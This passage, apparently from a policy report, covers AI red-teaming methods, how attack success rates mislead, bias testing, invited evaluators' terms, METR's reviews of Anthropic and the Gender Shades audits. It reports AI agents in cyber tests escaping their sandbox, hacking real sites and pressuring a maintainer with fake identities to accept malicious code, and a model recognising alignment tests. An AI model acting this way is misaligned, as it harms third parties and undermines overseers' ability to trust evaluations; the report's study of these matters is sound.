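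A cheaper approach is to have software imitate different people. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite test prompts from the viewpoint of an invented expert or ordinary user. The resulting prompts were no less varied than those from an existing automated method, and their success rate was up to 144.1% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 24%. A 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* lets developers choose the personas or have software generate them. It remains unclear whether a model imitating a Korean grandmother would find the same problems as a real one, and tests using a persona built from a model's own stereotypes could easily miss biases that the model shares.

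The result of an automated bias test can also depend on which model writes the questions. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) had seven models each write 1,000 questions designed to draw out hostile remarks about a group, then put them to four chatbots with "women" as the group. Llama 3 8B looked the most biased of the four on all seven sets combined, but the least biased on Mistral 7B's questions alone.

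That test counted toxic language, so it would not detect an AI career adviser that is polite but encourages men more than women. The same paper shows how a standard score can miss such a difference. Five models summarized 250 invented résumés, each in four versions that differed only in the ethnicity suggested by the name. Each model's summaries scored about the same for every group on a common measure of quality. But another model, acting as a hiring manager, chose white candidates about 5% more often than Black or Hispanic ones when it was given Llama 2's summaries.

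### What instructions change

Instructions strongly affect where testers look. *STAR* used software to sort four sets of conversations into 20 topics: its own, Anthropic's, those from DEF CON 2023, and those that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged because it behaved badly. The shares below combine related topics.

| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON 2023 | *STAR* | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
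| Bias, racism and hatred of groups | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Crime, drugs, explosives and other malicious acts | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | less than 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 6% | 3% | 34% |

*STAR* told its testers to look for bias, and half of their conversations dealt with it. Anthropic gave its testers open instructions, and nearly half of their attempts concerned crime and similar subjects. Testers in all three exercises spent little time on advice, the largest category among the users' complaints. Those users may have flagged answers that were merely unhelpful, and they all used one company's product. Even so, subtle unequal treatment in advice could do a lot of damage.

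Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied the wording of instructions more systematically. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. They then took five sets of instructions that organizations had given to human testers and used a model to rewrite them for different harms and levels of detail. The same model followed the resulting 45 versions to attack five target models, producing 20,812 usable results.

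| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). If testers find little in some area, their instructions may be part of the reason.

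The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The comparisons rest on five original sets of instructions, which differ in other ways besides whether they include examples or definitions. The harms tested were loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm, not bias. All the testers were software, and people may respond differently. An organizer could reasonably give testers examples and keep the detailed definitions for the judges, but someone should try this with people before recommending it widely.

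There is even less evidence on how testers' time and expertise affect what they find. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers were much more effective than others, but did not know enough about them to explain why. Nobody appears to have counted the distinct biases found by human testers randomly assigned to work for an hour or a week, or by specialists and members of the public testing the same model.

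### When success rates can be compared

An exercise's success rate depends on how many times testers can put each question to the chatbot. Suppose chatbot A gives a biased answer 5% of the time and chatbot B does so 10% of the time. If testers ask B each question once, their success rate is about 10%. If they ask A each question seven times and count a success when any answer is biased, their success rate is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The reported rate for A is then three times the rate for B, even though someone who asks once is twice as likely to get a biased answer from B.

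Differences between judges can produce the same gap even when effort is equal. If each chatbot gives ten biased answers in 100, a judge who flags only those ten reports a rate of 10%, while a judge who also flags 20 harmless answers reports 30%. The two rates would be even harder to compare if the testers in one exercise also asked more provocative questions.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which requires the same kind of goal and the same way of counting success. Each rate must also measure its quantity accurately, which depends on the questions and the judge.

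Published research often fails the first condition. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

The second condition can fail even with a judge who is equally accurate on both systems. If *p* is the true share of harmful answers, then on average

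measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × *p*) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − *p*))

In an example from the paper, *p* is 50% for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second system's harmful answers but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. The systems are equally safe, so the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

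In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models to eight commonly used automated judges. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The second judge had flagged many refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals of requests about bombs and weapons. A single human reader found little difference between the models. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 research papers, of which five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

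The questions can also be a poor measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activity, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was supposed to test.

Bias is harder to test for because people dispute what counts as bias. Nobody can calculate how often a judge errs in identifying stereotypes, for example, until organizers decide what a stereotype is. In a 2024 survey of red teaming, Feffer and colleagues used the term "dissentive risks" for harms with complex or contested outcomes, such as stereotyping and hate speech. They also found that red teaming lacked structure, and they drew up questions for organizers to answer publicly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likewise describes a field without agreed scope or criteria.

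*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that small samples add to the uncertainty. Larger samples would narrow the margin of error, but they would not make two differently run exercises comparable. A developer can still learn a lot by rerunning the same questions after changing a model, with the same number of tries and the same judges, provided the judges are equally reliable on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt exercises that only try to show that a harm can occur, for which one well-documented biased answer is enough, whatever the success rate.

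### The strain on testers

Testers may read a lot of abusive material, and they also help produce it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes this as the main difference from content moderation, where workers review material made by other people. There is little evidence on how the work affects testers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content for a living, but only nine had done any red teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) therefore bases much of its argument on research on moderators, who can develop lasting symptoms after repeated exposure to traumatic material.

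The most detailed measurements come from South Korea, where many people look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to express that prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They often asked for prejudiced speech outright, so these successes don't show how often the chatbots produce it without being asked.

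Distress rose over the session with an effect size of 1.08, where 0.8 is usually considered large. Negative feelings rose almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, though their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future would not turn out well. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an open bounty might do more harm.

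The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress could have come from remembering past discrimination or from doing a tiring task. Many participants also said that protecting others gave them a sense of purpose. Of the 20 participants, 14 wanted more time, and none reported lasting distress.

Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, reported few negative emotions, and some found the work fun. They could preview a harmful conversation and skip it, and they had a group chat with the research staff. But the well-being survey was optional and went only to reviewers who had completed ten tasks, so it missed anyone who had quit in distress before reaching that number.

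Together, *STAR* and the Korean study suggest that organizers should not automatically ask members of a group to attack a model using prejudice against their own group. *STAR* found no advantage in doing so, and it may be very distressing. Group members could instead say which harms to look for and judge a limited number of answers, while other people or software do most of the attacking. This may not work for every prejudice. *STAR* tested for racial and gender stereotypes, which most Americans know, but an outsider might never think to ask about regional universities in Korea.

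*STAR* paid testers for their time, so they could take breaks without losing money. A bounty pays testers for each finding, which rewards them for continuing when they should stop.

### From red teaming to less harm in use

No controlled study appears to have shown that red teaming reduces harm to the people who use a system. The closest evidence comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who randomly assigned testers to models without telling them which model they had. Some models wrote 16 answers at each turn and kept the two rated least harmful by a scoring program trained on data from earlier red teaming. Testers reported that these models were the hardest to attack, though often because their answers were evasive.

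The results of one exercise can make a model do better in the next. That is encouraging, but unlike most users, the testers were trying to cause trouble. Among models that Anthropic had trained to score well with the same rating program, larger models got clearly better ratings from the program, but the testers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. A developer that relied on the program alone could easily overestimate its progress.

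*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that most red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears. Testers seldom ask what a user would do with it, or what the same user could have done without AI. For biased career advice, the relevant comparison might be a human adviser, who may also be biased. Majumdar and colleagues add that red teaming becomes a performance unless the organization tracks each finding, repairs what it can and checks that the repair has not caused new problems.

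A developer could test the whole process directly by preparing two versions of a model, one repaired with outsiders' findings and one repaired using only the developer's own tests, and assigning users to them at random. Independent judges would rate a random sample of ordinary conversations without knowing which version had produced them. Detecting a small drop in harmful answers would take thousands of conversations with each version. Detecting unequal advice would require a separate comparison of what similar men and women were told. Half of the users would get a version with known flaws, so the trial would have to be short and exclude any flaws that were dangerous.

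## Testers invited in by developers

Developers also invite outsiders to test their models, often before release and with access the public never gets. These testers can compare early versions, switch off safeguards and sometimes read internal documents. Their published reports can show what testers can find with this access. But the developer picks the testers and often must approve what they publish, so nobody can use the reports to estimate how often invited testers find serious flaws or how often developers ignore those flaws.

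### The terms of an invitation

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of the terms for invited testers. It covers three kinds of work: outside laboratories run their own tests of a model, outside reviewers check the methods behind OpenAI's tests, and specialists try the model on tasks from their field and rate how much it helped.

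OpenAI mostly chooses its testers, though in *Early access for safety testing* it also invited researchers to apply. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and three private evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company preferred not to name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot judge the evaluators' competence or independence.

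By default, testers get a model that is ready for the public. When a test requires more, OpenAI may provide early versions, models with fewer safeguards, or reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working through a problem). The traces can change what a result means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. Bias tests could have the same problem, since a model that recognizes a pair of matching résumés as a fairness test might treat them more evenly than it treats real applicants.

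OpenAI promises no minimum time for testing. It reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. But the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

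OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The compensation never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidential information and factual accuracy. The accuracy review can prevent mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI dispute a finding before anyone else has read it.

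One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published also requires testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and it makes the output of every unreleased version confidential. A tester who finds bias in an early version that is never released would therefore need permission to describe it, even after the finished model is out. Another excerpt, written for researchers, exempts noncommercial publications about the version that the public can use, so a researcher could repeat the 400 pairs of career questions after the launch and publish the gap.

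OpenAI does not describe a general duty to act on testers' findings. It came closest with gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. Outsiders spent several weeks reviewing how OpenAI had estimated the worst misuse of the model, and OpenAI then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A developer could do the same for every outside finding with little effort. Without an independent check, though, readers still have to trust that the developer made the repairs it reports. After the three-week exercise, for example, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

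### How little of the testing concerns bias

OpenAI lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly working against the people in charge of it) as areas for independent evaluations. Outsiders tested GPT-5 on long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Neither list includes bias. OpenAI also gives three examples of reports that assessors published themselves, by METR, Apollo and Irregular (a cybersecurity testing company), and none of them is about bias.

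Anthropic's arrangements have a similar emphasis. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about models that might act against their developer or automate research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

These choices follow from what the developers want outsiders to confirm. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes third-party assessments as a way to check claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". A developer's safety framework may require it to show that a model cannot give dangerous help with biology. Outsiders have no similar claim to check about whether a model advises men and women equally if no framework requires the developer to show that it does.

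Some invited testing may still cover bias. The GPT-4o testers together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, making them much more like the participants in Singapore's 2024 event than a small team of security specialists. Expert probing would also work for bias. For GPT-5, specialists invented biological scenarios and judged how much the model would help a novice. Recruiters or welfare officers could similarly invent cases from their own work and look for unequal treatment.

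OpenAI's playbook would help with only part of this. It recommends that reports state the exact system, the number of attempts and the scoring method, all of which a bias audit needs. But it covers tests of what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it compares with others, and leaves open how outsiders should test what a model tends to do. Bias testing belongs in that last category because it checks whether a model gives men and women equal advice, which any capable model can do.

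### The August 2026 disclosures

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an invited tester, had to report an incident that its own tests had helped to cause. It had been measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. Some agents had left the simulation's intended boundaries and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

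UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. The table combines its figures with the number of affected runs for each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also reused a credential that another company's model had left in public. One early transgression could therefore have led to several later ones, and the difference between the two models may be partly due to which agent happened to go first.

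AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the event still fits the definition of an incident because GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. AISI also admitted that it had given the agents internet access without explaining what they could use it for, had no live monitoring built for the test, and in some runs had set up the task so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

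The case is good evidence for giving testers privileged access. AISI could switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so it saw behavior that a tester using the public product might never have seen. For the same reason, its counts are a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI cautioned that it could not yet tell how likely the behavior was elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

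Irregular, a second tester, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, and OpenAI described the incident in a post on August 4. AISI published its own report the same day, naming both models and including its own mistakes, after telling OpenAI only the day before. As a government institute, AISI could publish without a customer's approval, which a private tester under a contract like OpenAI's would have needed.

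Anthropic's incidents were similar to Irregular's. At the end of July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that an outside partner had misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that this search had missed. It came to light in August because the company was collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, which had not yet reviewed anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

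Part of the trouble, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, was that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and each side had different expectations of the tests that allowed internet access. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both weak operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI decided to require a specific justification for internet access, and Anthropic confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

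These precautions make sense for agents that can attack computers. Developers have much less reason to impose them on bias testers, because testers don't need live internet access or a model with its safeguards removed to ask paired career questions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has published several reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. The reviews are unusual because METR sees material that the public does not. For the first, Anthropic gave METR both a redacted and an unredacted draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can tell readers whether the redacted parts would have changed their minds.

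Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument combined the claims that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

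Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the redactions made the company look better, whatever the reason for them. METR could warn readers of this, but readers could not examine the examples.

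Agreement that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited does not last long when abilities are growing. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

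METR worked under different publication terms each time. The table includes its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the study, and Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* summarizes it.

| Work | What METR could examine | Company's power over the text | What the companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence | Approval of private evidence, but no editorial control | Nothing else important to the conclusions, beyond what the report notes |
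| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto over the whole review or any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Staff, internal data and tools | Redaction of nonpublic information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The company with a full veto removed nothing, but a few weeks later the weaker right to redact led to heavy cuts. The most likely explanation is that METR saw far more the second time, so Anthropic had more to protect. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that the company could no longer veto METR's reports. This is an improvement because a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft without being asked. But redactions can still remove the evidence readers need to check a report's conclusions, even when the conclusions are left intact.

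### Whether invited testers can be independent

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury as saying that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Inviting testers in only partly corrects this, because the developer still decides whom to let in, what they see and whether they return. Paying testers regardless of what they find removes the crudest incentive to please the company, but those who want another contract still have a reason to please it.

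METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data. It still depended on the company in other ways. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

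Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

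The objection about authority seems right, as the dropped check illustrates. The one about staff is also plausible, because METR, a small organization, has examined both OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's risk reports, and AISI planned to have it review the July incident as well. The claim that closeness has made METR uncritical has less support. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic expected to revise the report. The October review was at least as blunt. However, readers see only the reviews that companies agreed to, and a company that feared a harsh review could choose not to invite a reviewer.

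Evaluators can respond by setting their own standards. METR insists on the right to disclose whether a company has redacted a report and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Through such a disclosure in November, readers learned that they were taking much of a report's conclusion on trust. Others are drafting broader rules. Brundage (2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarizes that paper's eight principles for audits, which include independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. NAAIMES (2026), a network of ten members including the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, has published best practices for third-party evaluators.

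Standards work best when a developer cannot choose a tester who ignores them. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve in full. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team uses Anthropic's offices and equipment. Unless the law requires an audit, the company also decides who qualifies.

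Public funding addresses the money problem more directly. The best evidence for this here is AISI's prompt report on two major developers and on itself, though one case cannot separate the effect of public money from that of the institute's official standing. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access, since AISI needed the companies' cooperation to turn off their filters. For private evaluators, an article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and insufficient. A tester would then be less afraid of losing one client. But the article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. That group belongs to the developers, so someone else would need to choose the testers and topics, or bias could remain as neglected as it is now.

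The right to publish probably matters most in testing for bias. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should share as much as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as material on weapons or ways around safeguards. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. Neither reason applies to a count of how often a chatbot advises women to ask for more money. A developer could let bias testers publish their prompts, counts and methods in full, and others could then repeat the test on the public product without an invitation.

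## What companies did after outsiders published bias findings

The main reason to let bias testers publish is that publicity may get the bias fixed. This is hard to show, because someone has to measure the bias before publication, measure it again the same way afterward, and ideally do the same for similar products that the publication left out. Researchers have come closest to doing this with software that analyzes faces.

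### The Gender Shades audit

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these programs as part of larger face-analysis packages. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they explain that they picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share. They added Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western countries work better on Western faces, and Asian systems on Asian faces. None of the three companies gave accuracy figures on standard tests in its documentation.

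The standard tests would not have revealed much, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two widely used collections of photographs had lighter skin. In one of the collections, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which rank high for the number of women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest grades as "darker". They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each one covers many shades of skin.

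The table gives the share of each group that the software assigned to the wrong gender.

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's software misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women but only one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only the first column might have thought all three products were usable.

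Photo quality could have explained some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa's parliament, where the portraits were similar in resolution to the European ones and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other members.

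Gebru worked for the research arm of Microsoft, one of the companies tested, so the audit was not done entirely by outsiders. Microsoft's product did best in the paper's tests, but it still misclassified about a fifth of darker-skinned women.

### The retest

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' software again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Buolamwini's project page at MIT calls this a "coordinated bias disclosure study", a term adapted from software security. The companies received their results privately before the published audit named them. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit.

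Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. In the table below, the 2018 figures for the three named companies are limits calculated from the range of improvements.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
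|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | At most 3.1% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% to 16.8% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 4.3% to 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Microsoft's software misclassified about 56 of the 271 women in 2017 and no more than eight in 2018. Amazon's software misclassified about 85 of them in 2018. That year, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the other three companies before the audit.

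### Whether naming the companies caused the improvement

More than a year passed between the two tests, and companies update their software whether or not anyone criticizes it. Some of the improvement may have come before the companies heard about the audit. Amazon and Kairos had the same time to improve, so the comparison with them helps separate the audit's effect from that of routine updates.

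Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could in principle have improved as much as the named companies from a worse starting point. This is very unlikely for Amazon, because a drop of even 17.7 points, the smallest among the named companies, would mean its error rate started at 49%, about the same as random guessing. With the same drop, Kairos would have started at about 40%, which is possible but worse than any of the three companies in the first audit.

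The small number of companies is a bigger weakness. There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so if naming made no difference, the three named companies would still have the three lowest error rates one time in ten. The researchers also chose which companies to name, partly because those companies had invested heavily in AI, and they may have been about to improve anyway. But Amazon also had plenty of money to spend on AI, so a lack of resources can't explain its result.

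The companies may also have tuned their software to the test. The paper told readers where to download the portraits, and a developer could have trained its model on them, or on similar official portraits, and done well in the retest without helping anyone else. The pictures were also easy, with people facing the camera in a fixed pose, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs. The size of the improvement for darker-skinned women does not show whether the companies concentrated on that group, because those women accounted for 61% to 72% of the original errors and any general upgrade would have helped them most.

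An auditor could publish half of the portraits and keep the rest secret to detect whether a company has tuned its software to the test. Suppose the software starts with an error rate of 20% on darker-skinned women, or about 27 errors in each half. If it later makes three errors on the published half and 25 on the secret half, the company has tuned it to the published portraits. If it makes only three errors on each half, the software has improved, at least for portraits of this kind.

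Even with these doubts, the audit probably contributed to the result. Once the paper was out, Amazon and Kairos also had access to the finding and the test, and could easily have checked their own products. This suggests that companies respond mainly when a finding names them, and that publishing a method is not enough. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the private warning from that of the publicity, because the same three companies got both.

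A lower error rate on these portraits also may not mean less harm. Members of Queer in AI objected to software that guesses gender, no matter how accurate it is, and software that recognizes darker-skinned women better can make it easier to watch them. In a 2023 update, *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still struggled to understand the real-world impact of audits like theirs.

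### How disclosure affects software patches

Security researchers have far more cases to study. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used data from CERT/CC and the security company SecurityFocus to study how quickly companies fix vulnerabilities and whether publication speeds them up. In a 2006 version of the study, they estimated that disclosure made a company 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

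The 137% can be read as an increase in the chance that a company patches an unfixed vulnerability on any given day. Suppose that chance is 2% while the vulnerability is secret. Half of such vulnerabilities would then have a patch after about 34 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 4.7%, half would have one after about 14 days.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, interprets the data differently. It plotted how long the vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and presented the curves as evidence against the popular belief that publicity makes companies patch faster. A simple plot can mislead because some finders go public when a company has ignored them, so the published vulnerabilities will include many from slow companies. The same problem could also distort a more careful estimate that leaves out something affecting both the finder's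 decision to publish and the company's speed.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies fixed vulnerabilities faster when they were severe or when CERT/CC had handled them. They suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with the companies and that its analysis of each vulnerability was useful to them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar intermediary for bias, because who delivers a report may matter as well as whether the public knows about it.

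How quickly companies patch published security holes is only a rough guide to how they respond to published bias findings. Publishing a security hole alerts attackers, so the company has to fix it quickly. A bias finding creates no such emergency. The company mainly faces embarrassment, lost customers or a regulator's questions, and that pressure may be strong for a week and then fade.

Researchers can easily measure how long a patch took because it has a release date. With bias, a developer can release a new model within a month and call the problem fixed when the gap between groups has only narrowed. The size of the remaining gap matters more than the date of the announcement, and measuring it requires a retest like Raji and Buolamwini's.

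Security research also suggests that when several companies share a flaw, some may take much longer than others to fix it. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied vulnerabilities that affected products from more than one organization. The median delay between the first product's patch and the last one's ranged from 35 days to more than a year. Companies were this slow even under the threat of attack, so a biased answer that appears in every major chatbot could easily persist in some of them after the first company fixes it.

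### Google's answers about Italians and Algerians

On August 23, 2026, a French comedian who performs as Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches. She typed, in French, that she was alone with an Italian. The AI summary above the search results included advice to enjoy the Italian charm but listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. She then typed the same sentence about an Algerian, and by its second sentence the summary listed emergency numbers, including the police, in case she felt in danger. Saliou (2026) quotes both answers in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, an article for the French news site Next.

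This was a small paired test in which only the nationality changed. Both answers mention safety, so the contrast is less extreme than some of the coverage implied, but it is still hard to defend because the comedian had said nothing else about either man.

A single pair shows little about how often this happens. If the summary included the police number half the time, whatever the nationality, one pair in four would show the number for the Algerian and not for the Italian. Google told reporters that the answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group, which is compatible with this kind of chance variation.

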